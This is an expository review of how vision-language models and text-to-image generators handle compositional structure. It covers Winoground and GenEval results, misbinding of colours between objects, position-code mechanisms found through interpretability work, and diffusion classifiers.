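The scoring methods differ, so small differences between rows mean little. But a model that treated captions as bags of words, or only preferred plausible captions, could not reach the highest scores, so the newest models must use the arrangement of the words on most items. Winoground came out in 2022, though, so newer models may have trained on some of its items.

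Hard negatives raised Molmo-7B's score by 5.3 points, or about 21 items, but none of the earlier retrained versions of CLIP that Peleg and colleagues tested improved on CLIP's group score. Perhaps hard negatives work better on a model that can already compare a caption with separate parts of the picture.

Ramos and colleagues tested eleven models, all with open weights and at most 31 billion parameters, so 75.5% is probably a low estimate for the strongest systems of late 2026. The models included three generations of Qwen at the same size, and the latest, Qwen3.8-27B, scored below its predecessors under nearly every rule. A version of Gemma 4 with no separate vision encoder scored lowest on every benchmark. This suggests that the encoder matters, but the model also differs from the others in other ways.

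### Adding parsed sentence structure to the prompt

If a model misreads who does what to whom, a parser could supply that information. Bhattacharya used a grammar program to turn each caption into triples of subject, relation and object, such as "dog, chasing, cat". A score term based on such triples had not helped CLIP, but a multimodal language model can read them in its prompt:

| | Text | Image | Group |
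|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, caption only | 45.3 | 36.8 | 27.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, with triples | 36.5 | 30.8 | 20.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, caption only | 74.5 | 72.0 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, with triples | 74.5 | 73.5 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, with filtered triples | 76.0 | 72.0 | 66.0 |

In the last version, Qwen3-VL first selects the triples relevant to the picture, then judges the match using only those. Bhattacharya suggests that LLaVA got worse because it relied on what the prompt listed instead of the picture.

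Qwen3-VL's best gain is 3.2 points, or 13 of 400 items, which could easily be partly luck. The experiment has no two-step version without a parse, so the extra step may have helped more than the syntax did. The paper also describes Qwen3-VL's scoring inconsistently, as a cosine similarity in one place and as the probability of "yes" in another.

A second experiment exchanged the subject and object of each caption before scoring. Qwen3-VL's group score fell from 62.8% to 43.0%, LLaVA's from 27.5% to 20.3% and CLIP's from 9.0% to 7.5%. Bhattacharya interprets Qwen3-VL's remaining 43% as partial sensitivity to structure, since the swap lowers performance without destroying it. But the 43% can't be interpreted without knowing how many captions the swap reversed, because many Winoground captions have no clear subject and object to exchange. Where the swap turns "the dog is chasing the cat" into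 "the cat is chasing the dog", a model that identifies subject and object perfectly should choose the wrong picture and score zero. The larger drop for Qwen3-VL suggests that it uses these roles more than the other models do.

### Separating errors of sight from errors of language

A wrong answer on Winoground may come from misreading the caption or the picture. An experiment in *The Role of Chain-of-Thought* helps separate the two. GPT-4V described each image, and GPT-4 chose the caption from that description without receiving the image. The text score was 72.25%, or 78.75% when GPT-4 reasoned before answering. GPT-4V scored 69.25% when it answered directly from the image, and 80.0% with the image, its own description and reasoning. The descriptions therefore contained most of the information the task required. GPT-4V had recognised enough in many of the pictures it got wrong, but had not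 used that information when answering directly.

Crowded pictures are harder for these models. In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) borrowed tasks from psychology that need very little language. In the easy search, the model reports whether a picture of red circles also contains a green one. In the hard search, it looks for a green L among red Ls and green Ts. The picture contains green things and Ls whether or not the target is there, so a list of features can't reveal it, as in the visual search test of CLIP's image vectors.

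They tested four leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 4 to 50 other objects in the picture. All four were perfect at the easy search. On the hard search, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as the number grew. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the easy search requires only telling colours apart, while the hard one also requires telling small Ls from small Ts.

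Campbell and colleagues' scene description test is better evidence of interference between objects. The models listed the objects in pictures of 10 to 15 flat shapes or 8 to 12 solid ones, and the researchers varied how often objects shared features. They counted triplets such as a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle, where mixing up the features could produce a yellow X that isn't in the picture. Errors increased with the number of triplets as well as with the number of objects.

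In a task about pairs of shapes, GPT-4V made fewer errors when each pair had its own image. It listed all the features correctly 100% of the time, compared with 85% when three pairs shared one image. Its accuracy at choosing the pair with the same relations as a reference pair rose from 91% to 99%. Both versions required the same reasoning, so most of these errors came from handling several objects in one image.

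Campbell and colleagues conclude that such mistakes imply compositional representations, because a model with an unrelated code for every combination of colour and shape would have no shared "yellow" to attach to the wrong object. Their explanation fits the invented yellow X, but it doesn't rule out simpler causes, such as poor information about where each object is.

### Colours taken from a neighbouring object

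Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *InstaBind-Lite*, looked for the same kind of error in natural photographs. They collected 524 images containing rows of three to six similar objects, such as cars or umbrellas, and wrote 9,580 questions like "What color is the leftmost car?" A wrong answer counts as misbinding if it would be correct for another object in the row.

Gemini 3.5 Flash misbound on 5.8% of the questions and Qwen3-VL-Plus on 9.3%, while five smaller open models did so on 14% to 34%. About 81% of the misbindings came from the object next to the right one. With this mix of row lengths, random mix-ups would already involve neighbours about 60% of the time. In a row of three, for example, four of the six possible mix-ups are between neighbours.

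Xu and colleagues also cropped the image to the object in question, with a small margin, and asked for its colour directly. The table covers 4,261 questions and gives percentages:

| | Accuracy, full image | Misbinding, full image | Accuracy, crop | Misbinding, crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 47.9 | 34.3 | 68.1 | 15.2 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 62.2 | 21.8 | 71.4 | 11.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 69.9 | 13.6 | 66.7 | 13.4 |
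| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 71.5 | 7.2 | 71.5 | 9.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 74.2 | 8.9 | 71.8 | 10.0 |

LLaVA-1.5 clearly confuses neighbouring objects, since cropping most of them out more than halves its misbinding rate. For the two strongest models, the rate is slightly higher on the crops. A crop may still contain part of a neighbour, but many of these errors are probably coincidences, in which the model misjudges a colour and its wrong answer happens to match another object. The last two rows are therefore weak evidence of a binding problem. Both models also get more than a quarter of the crops wrong, so either they have trouble naming the colours or the reference answers are sometimes debatable.

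Asking models to list all the objects and their colours before answering reduced InternVL3's misbinding rate over all the questions from 14.0% to 9.7%, but it also reduced LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 54% to 32%.

### Perception errors in the models of late 2026

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, 316 of them with an image. The questions come in groups of four close variants. Besides ordinary accuracy, the researchers calculated a stricter score, which is how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each (16 right answers in a row). The last three columns give the stricter score by type of question.

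| | Ordinary accuracy | All 16 correct | Maths and algorithms | Space and position | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 | 98.3 | 90.1 | 90.2 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 85.8 | 97.5 | 86.4 | 77.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 73.7 | 83.3 | 74.3 | 62.4 |

Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting (23%). An AI model, Claude Fable 5.2, classified the errors, and a second model attributed 72% to visual perception.

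The 73% figure depends on the choice of questions and models. More than half of the questions include an image, and the researchers accepted only questions that at least one model failed. The four lowest-scoring models also account for about half of all failures. Vision is no longer a clear weak point for GPT-6.2 Astra, whose strict score is 90.2% on vision and 88.9% on reasoning and language.

Two other results support the claim that perception is a separate difficulty for most models. When Kelly and colleagues lowered the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon, its strict score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on maths and algorithms but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision. People also did best on vision questions and worst on maths, the opposite of the models.

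Language still caused some errors. In 8% of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of a puzzle whose details had changed. A similar reliance on language priors inflated scores on ARO. But the exam has no pairs of captions with swapped words, so it doesn't measure how well these models represent who does what to whom.

### Position codes that link objects to their properties

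To name an object's colour correctly, a multimodal language model has to find that colour among hundreds of patch vectors. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) found that Qwen2-VL-7B first locates the object, then uses that position to look up the object's features.

The lookup relies on attention. Each patch has a key, which determines how strongly a given query selects it, and a value, which is the information it passes on. Here is a simplified example with made-up keys that contain only a position code:

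| | Key | Value | Key after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square on the left | (1, 0) | red | (0, 1) |
| Blue circle on the right | (0, 1) | blue | (1, 0) |

For a question about the square, the model forms the query (1, 0). The query's dot product is 1 with the left object's key and 0 with the right object's key, so the model retrieves "red". After the swap, the same query matches the blue circle, and the model answers "blue", although the picture and the question are unchanged.

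Assouel and colleagues made this swap in the real model, using pictures of four objects in a two-by-two grid. To estimate the difference between two position codes, they averaged the difference between the keys at those positions over many images. The average contained position and very little about any particular colour or shape. They then added it to the keys of one object and subtracted it from those of the other. In layers 21 to 28, the swap was 93% to 99% effective at making the model name the other object's colour, but it was far less effective in earlier layers.

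Another experiment tested the two steps separately. The model had to complete a sentence that already described one of two objects. The researchers copied the output of individual attention heads, the units that carry out attention within a layer, from a run in which the objects had swapped places. Copying certain heads in layers 18 to 21 made the model more likely to give the colour of the object it had already described, as if it had the wrong position. For heads in layers 21 to 27, they copied from a run with a different object in the same place, and the model became more likely to give that object's colour. The first group therefore seems to carry the position, and the second the features found there.

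Position codes can bind "red" to "cube" because the colour and the shape occupy the same patches. They are not enough to determine who is chasing whom, since a dog chasing a cat can be on either side of it. None of these experiments tested actions.

The mechanism also helps explain errors in crowded scenes. Assouel and colleagues had the model name the one object that a caption left out, and found weaker position codes when the objects shared colours and shapes. They then replaced the model's internal vector at layer 18 with an average from scenes with more distinct objects, where the missing object was in the same place:

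| | Distinct objects | Shared features | Shared features, vector replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 objects | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 16 objects | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The replacement recovered about half of the lost accuracy, which shows that part of the problem arises when the model tries to find the object, before it retrieves the object's colour. The replacement isn't a practical remedy, because the researchers had to know the right position to choose it.

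### The image encoder as the source of position

Cui and colleagues used five multimodal language models to study where these codes come from. Their pictures show three objects in a row or column, and the model names the object on a given side of another. In Qwen2-VL-7B, they took the vector at the last word of the question from a run with different colours and a different direction, and copied it into the current run. When they copied it at layers 20 to 22, the model named the colour at the other run's position in the current picture. From layer 23, it named the other run's colour instead. Assouel and colleagues found the same order, with position first and features afterwards.

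To trace the position information back to the image encoder, Cui and colleagues swapped the image vectors of the left and right objects. They took the replacements from a second picture, arranged so that the colours stayed the same. Swapping only the objects' vectors did not reliably change the model's answer. When they also swapped the vectors for the strips of background around the objects, the model switched to the object on the opposite side. The encoder therefore spreads layout information over the background as well as the objects.

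This intervention acts at a different point from the key swap, which changed only the patches covering the objects, so the two results need not conflict. The key swap changes the final lookup of a colour, while exchanging the image vectors changes the information the model uses to identify which object the question is about.

The language model can partly replace a missing position signal. Cui and colleagues removed the signal by replacing each square's vectors with those of a same-coloured square shown alone in the middle of a picture, and the background's vectors with those from an empty image. Accuracy fell substantially but stayed above the 33.3% expected by chance. Swapping the squares' vectors in the language model's middle layers now changed the answer, so the language model had built its own position codes there, possibly from the order in which the image vectors arrive.

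Finally, they tried to correct errors in COCO photographs, where the model had to state how two objects were arranged. They took the directions that a linear probe used to detect position and added them to all the image vectors, without marking where the objects were. As a control, they added random directions. The table gives accuracy:

| | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen2-VL-2B |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 53% | 60% |
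| Random directions | 57% | 65% |
| Position directions | 72% | 82% |

The position directions corrected 40% of Gemma's errors and 54.5% of Qwen's, compared with 10% and 13% for the random directions. The strength of the change varied from item to item in these results, which may inflate the gains, but it varied for the random directions too. The improvement also persisted when the researchers chose the strength using separate images. Both models are small, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL was already close to perfect on these photographs.

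Directions learned from horizontal arrangements corrected 33% of errors about "above" and "below", almost as many as directions learned from vertical ones (35%). Cui and colleagues take this as evidence of a shared code for order. But knowing which object is on the left doesn't determine which one is on top, so the change could also help in a less specific way, for instance by making the model give more weight to layout in general.

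## Image generators: drawing who does what to whom

An image generator has to produce the relation from the caption alone, whereas a model that scores captions only has to choose between captions for a finished picture. The generator has no wrong options to reject, so the cues that let blind models pass ARO and SugarCrepe don't arise. But familiarity can still inflate the results, because a generator trained on many pictures of tigers chasing rabbits may draw that scene whenever the prompt mentions a tiger, a rabbit and a chase.

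Reversing the prompt can show whether a generator uses word order. Suppose a generator ignores word order and, when prompted with a tiger, a rabbit and chasing, makes the tiger the chaser in 80% of its pictures. It will get "a tiger chasing a rabbit" right 80% of the time and "a rabbit chasing a tiger" right at most 20% of the time. No picture of a single chase fits both prompts, so the two rates can't add up to more than 100% for a generator that ignores word order. An average above 50% over both prompts is therefore evidence that a generator uses word order, while a high score on the familiar prompt alone is not.

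### How a caption steers a diffusion model

Many image generators are diffusion models. In training, a program adds random noise to a picture, and the network learns to predict that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes the noise it predicts, step by step. The caption passes through a text encoder, often CLIP's or a language model such as T5, which typically supplies one vector for each word or part of a word. In cross-attention, each patch of the emerging picture takes a weighted sum of information from the words:

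a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ,

where vᵢ is the information from word i, and the weight aᵢ depends on the patch and on that word's vector. Because this is a sum, word order can affect the picture only if the text vectors already reflect it, through position markers or through the influence of neighbouring words.

In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) trained small generators from scratch on pictures of two shapes, with captions such as "red square above and to the left of blue circle". One version gave each word a fixed random vector without a position marker. It put the colours on the right shapes in 41.5% of its pictures, and also got the relation right in 20.7%. Both rates are close to chance, because the right shapes appeared in 86% of the pictures, so guessing the colours would succeed in about 43% and guessing both colours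 and positions in about 21.5%. With position markers, the two rates rose to 85.5% and 84.3%.

A generator also has to learn to use the information in the text vectors. In the successful version, at the first step, before any image was visible, one attention head used the relation word to mark part of the canvas, such as the top for "above". A later head used the shape word to give the marked area its shape. When Wang and colleagues blocked the first head's access to the relation word, accuracy on relations fell from 67% to 33%.

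### DALL-E 2 in 2022

Early informal tests suggested that image generators had trouble with binding. *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2* (Marcus, Davis and Aaronson, 2022) found that DALL-E 2, an OpenAI generator partly based on CLIP, usually showed a requested feature somewhere in the picture but not always on the right object.

Conwell and Ullman (2022) ran a larger test of relations in *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*. They chose eight physical relations, such as "in", "on" and "tied to", and seven that require an agent, such as "pushing", "kicking" and "helping". They also chose six objects, including a box, a teacup and a knife, and six agents, including a child, a robot and an iguana. For each relation, they picked five pairs of these mostly at random, which gave 75 prompts, and collected 18 pictures per prompt. Each of the 169 participants saw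 ten of these 18-picture sets and selected every picture that matched its prompt.

On average, participants accepted 22.2% of the pictures, and no relation had a rate significantly above 50%. The rate was 28.4% for prompts with an agent and 16.9% for physical relations. Conwell and Ullman suspect that people were generous with relations such as "helping", since a picture of one robot touching another could count as help.

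Results for the same relation varied widely. Participants accepted 87% of the pictures for "child touching a bowl" but 11% of those for "a monkey touching an iguana". DALL-E 2 drew a spoon in a cup easily but not a cup on a spoon. Conwell and Ullman conclude that its successes probably came from familiar scenes in the training data rather than a general grasp of "in" or "on".

The low scores on such simple prompts support that conclusion, but neither example tests word order alone. Touching is symmetric, so swapping the nouns to get "an iguana touching a monkey" doesn't change the scene, and the cup and spoon prompts use different prepositions. The random pairing also produced prompts such as "a box on a knife", which may be hard to draw even for a generator that represents the relation correctly.

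### Reversing a familiar relation

Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with DALL-E 3 in *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*. They changed 25 of the prompts because the system's content rules blocked some of the originals. DALL-E 3 did better than DALL-E 2 on every relation that both studies tested. People accepted more than 80% of its pictures on average for "in", "on" and "near", compared with less than 40% of DALL-E 2's.

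They then took 30 prompts and swapped the subject and object of each. People accepted significantly fewer pictures for the reversed prompts. The drop was large for "on", "in" and "chasing" but almost absent for "near" and "touching", where swapping doesn't change the meaning. DALL-E 3 also scored low on most kinds of prompts with two relations, such as "a spoon tied to a box, with the box near a cylinder".

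Fu and colleagues attribute the drop to the rarity of the reversed scenes in the training data. To test this, they used GPT-3 to estimate how probable each prompt was. More probable prompts got better pictures, but the correlation was only 0.09, so the estimates explain less than 1% of the variation in picture quality. Either they are a poor guide to how common the scenes were in DALL-E 3's training data, or something other than rarity causes most of the drop.

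A reversal between two plausible scenes is a fairer test. *Evaluating Semantic Variation in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024) reports that DALL-E 3 drew "a dog chasing a cat" correctly in 21 of 30 pictures and did far worse on "a cat chasing a dog". A generator that ignored word order could produce the same pattern by usually drawing the dog as the chaser. The paper also describes fine-tuning SDXL, an open generator, on a balanced set of cats chasing mice and mice chasing cats to try to fix this. For "a mouse chasing a cat", pictures with an animal facing the wrong way fell from seven to zero, but pictures with the roles reversed rose from two to six.

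### GenEval and its successors

Most current results come from automatic benchmarks, which need another model to judge the pictures. *GenEval* (2023) uses an object detector to check whether a picture contains what the prompt describes. Its 553 prompts cover objects, colours, counts, four positions such as "left of", and which of two objects has which colour, but none describes an action.

In *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025), three people judged each picture that eight generators made from the original prompts. The table compares the automatic and human scores for six of them. The last column shows the human score after a language model had expanded the prompts.

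| | Text encoder | Automatic score | Human score | Human score, expanded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | CLIP | 44.8 | 42.5 | – |
| SDXL | CLIP | 53.5 | 56.6 | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | CLIP and T5 | 69.6 | 77.0 | 92.8 |
| Flux.1-dev | CLIP and T5 | 62.9 | 73.1 | 95.3 |
| Qwen-Image | Qwen2.5-VL | 81.4 | 92.4 | 94.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | Undisclosed | 75.4 | 93.1 | 96.7 |

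When people judge the images, the best generators get nearly all of GenEval's prompts right, including those about which object has which colour. GenEval's object detector increasingly rejects correct pictures, because newer generators produce images unlike the photographs the detector was trained on.

T2I-CompBench, another common benchmark, includes actions but scores them with CLIP, which has trouble with roles itself and is therefore unreliable for scoring them. *AgentComp* (2025) notes that old and new generators get almost identical scores on the action part of the benchmark.

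GenEval 2 adds verbs such as "chasing" between randomly chosen animals, which makes it harder to succeed by drawing a familiar scene. Each of its 800 prompts has three to ten parts (objects, attributes, counts and relations). For example, "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" has seven. The best of the eight generators got every part right for only 35.8% of prompts, and generators struggled most with spatial relations, verbs and counting. Accuracy on each part could still be fairly high. If errors were independent, a generator that got each part right 85% of the time would get about 37% of prompts with three to ten parts completely right. GenEval 2 also doesn't pair each prompt with its reversal, so it doesn't measure how often a generator draws both versions correctly.

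Generators have improved since then. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) tested newer ones on 801 deliberately extreme prompts, such as 23 dice that add up to 131. Nano Banana Pro met all the requirements of 23.9% of the prompts, compared with 5.5% for Nano Banana (Gemini 2.5 Flash Image). The score rose from 5.9% to 27.8% on prompts that contradict common sense, such as a losing football team celebrating. It rose only from 5.5% to 11.2% on spatial tasks, but those include three-point perspective and unfolded solids, which are much harder than drawing one animal chasing another. The results are therefore better evidence of progress than of any remaining weakness with word order.

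### Is the text encoder at fault?

Conwell and Ullman suggest that DALL-E 2's only explicit record of word order may be the position markers in CLIP's text encoder, and that later processing could easily obscure them. CLIP's final text vector loses many relations, but generators such as Stable Diffusion use its vectors for individual words, which may retain more relational information.

Generators that add a language model to CLIP, or replace CLIP with one, score higher in the table. But they are newer and differ in size, training data and image network design, so the language model may not be the reason. Having a language model doesn't ensure that a generator draws relations correctly. PixArt-Sigma uses T5, but when Wang and colleagues tested it on spatial relations, it did noticeably better than failure on only eight of 30 object pairs.

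Their own small generators allow a cleaner comparison because they differ only in their text encoder. The table shows what percentage of the time each generator drew the relation correctly, first with prompts worded as in training and then with "the" added before the second object.

| | Training wording | With "the" added |
|---|---|---|
| Random word vectors with position markers | 84.3 | 86.2 |
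| T5 | 80.8 | 49.8 |
| CLIP | 75.9 | 78.2 |

In a smaller version of the generator, CLIP and T5 both scored 81% with the training wording. So CLIP's word vectors contain enough information for this task, and T5 has no clear advantage. T5's score dropped sharply because T5 spreads information about the whole sentence across the word vectors, and the generator learned to read the relation mainly from the second shape's vector. Adding "the" shifts that vector in a direction that the generator treats as "lower left". These results come from three shapes, two colours and eight spatial relations, so T5 could still be better for varied captions or for verbs.

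Another way to test the text side is to expand the prompt while keeping the image generator the same. Expanded prompts raised Flux's human-rated score on GenEval from 73.1% to 95.3%, so Flux could draw many of the scenes it had gotten wrong. When GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the GenOlympiad prompts, GPT-Image-2.5's overall score rose from 14.9% to 33.0%, but its spatial score fell from 18.4% to 12.5%. Clearer descriptions may help less when the difficulty is geometric.

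### Using a generator to choose captions

A diffusion classifier turns a generator back into a model that chooses between captions. It adds noise to a picture, has the generator predict that noise under each caption, and picks the caption that gives the smallest error. For a caption c, the error is the average over many noise levels t of

w(t) × ‖ε − ε̂(z, t, c)‖²,

where ε is the noise added, z is the noisy picture, ε̂ is the predicted noise and w(t) is the weight given to that noise level. Every caption faces the same noise, which makes the comparison more precise.

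Here are some made-up errors for the photograph of the grazing horse:

| | Light noise | Medium noise | Heavy noise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the horse is eating the grass" | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| "the grass is eating the horse" | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.34 |

The classifier picks the wrong caption when it weights all noise levels equally. At light noise, the generator can predict the noise well without the caption, and at heavy noise, little of the original picture remains to compare with the caption. A higher weight on the medium level would give the right answer.

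The average error estimates how improbable the picture is given the caption. Unlike BLIP's captioning score, it doesn't include the probability of the caption itself, so it should be less affected by language priors.

*Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of Stable Diffusion with CLIP on ten benchmarks. The table gives some of the results in percent. The Winoground figures are text scores, and the What's Up figures cover only the furniture photographs. The paper's ARO relation scores are lower than the original ones, probably because it counts every case equally.

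| | Winoground | ARO relations | ARO attributes | ARO COCO order | What's Up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, small | 31 | 51 | 61 | 48 | 31 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 32 | 52 | 62 | 23 | 28 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 36 | 50 | 63 | 25 | 27 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 34 | 48 | 56 | 16 | 28 |
| Chance | 25 | 50 | 50 | 20 | 25 |

Earlier studies reported that diffusion classifiers beat CLIP on compositional tests. Across these 33 tasks, the advantage was mostly limited to spatial position, and CLIP was better at recognising and counting objects. On Winoground, excluding the 26 short items such as "fire truck", the diffusion models pass about 33% of items, compared with 27% for the small CLIP and 32% for a larger open CLIP.

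On CLEVR's coloured shapes, that larger open CLIP, used as a dual encoder, chose the caption with the right colours 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which uses the same CLIP's text encoder, was right 81% of the time. The text encoder's word vectors must therefore contain information about which colour belongs to which shape, and CLIP's usual comparison of image and text does not use it.

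Stable Diffusion 3 is the best generator of the three but often the worst classifier. Jeong and colleagues suspected that unfamiliar pictures were the cause, so they tested each model on pictures it had generated from GenEval prompts, keeping only those that three people accepted. Stable Diffusion 3 identified the right position in 89% of its own pictures but in only 33% to 42% of those from the other two models (guessing would give 25%). It also matched two colours to two objects in 95% of its own pictures. The CLIP models scored 36% to 55%, roughly what a model would get if it recognised both colours but guessed which object had which.

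A model's scores on its own pictures probably overstate its understanding. People accepted only 113 of the 400 pictures that Stable Diffusion 3 made for the position prompts. On all 400, the classifier still chose the original prompt 72% of the time, which means it did so for about 65% of the pictures people had rejected. Some of the rejected pictures were merely unclear, but the model may also detect traces of the prompt that are unrelated to where the objects are. Jeong and colleagues point out that it did better on the accepted pictures, so such traces can't fully explain the result.

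Changing the weights on the noise levels improved accuracy on pictures from other sources. Jeong and colleagues fitted the weights on 5% of each benchmark and used another 5% for validation. Stable Diffusion 3's accuracy rose from 63% to 98% on CLEVR's binding task and from 30% to 42% on What's Up. The weights followed a curve with only four adjustable numbers, far too few to store the right colour for each shape. The CLEVR result is therefore strong evidence that the generator could already bind colours to shapes, although the CLEVR scenes contain no actions.
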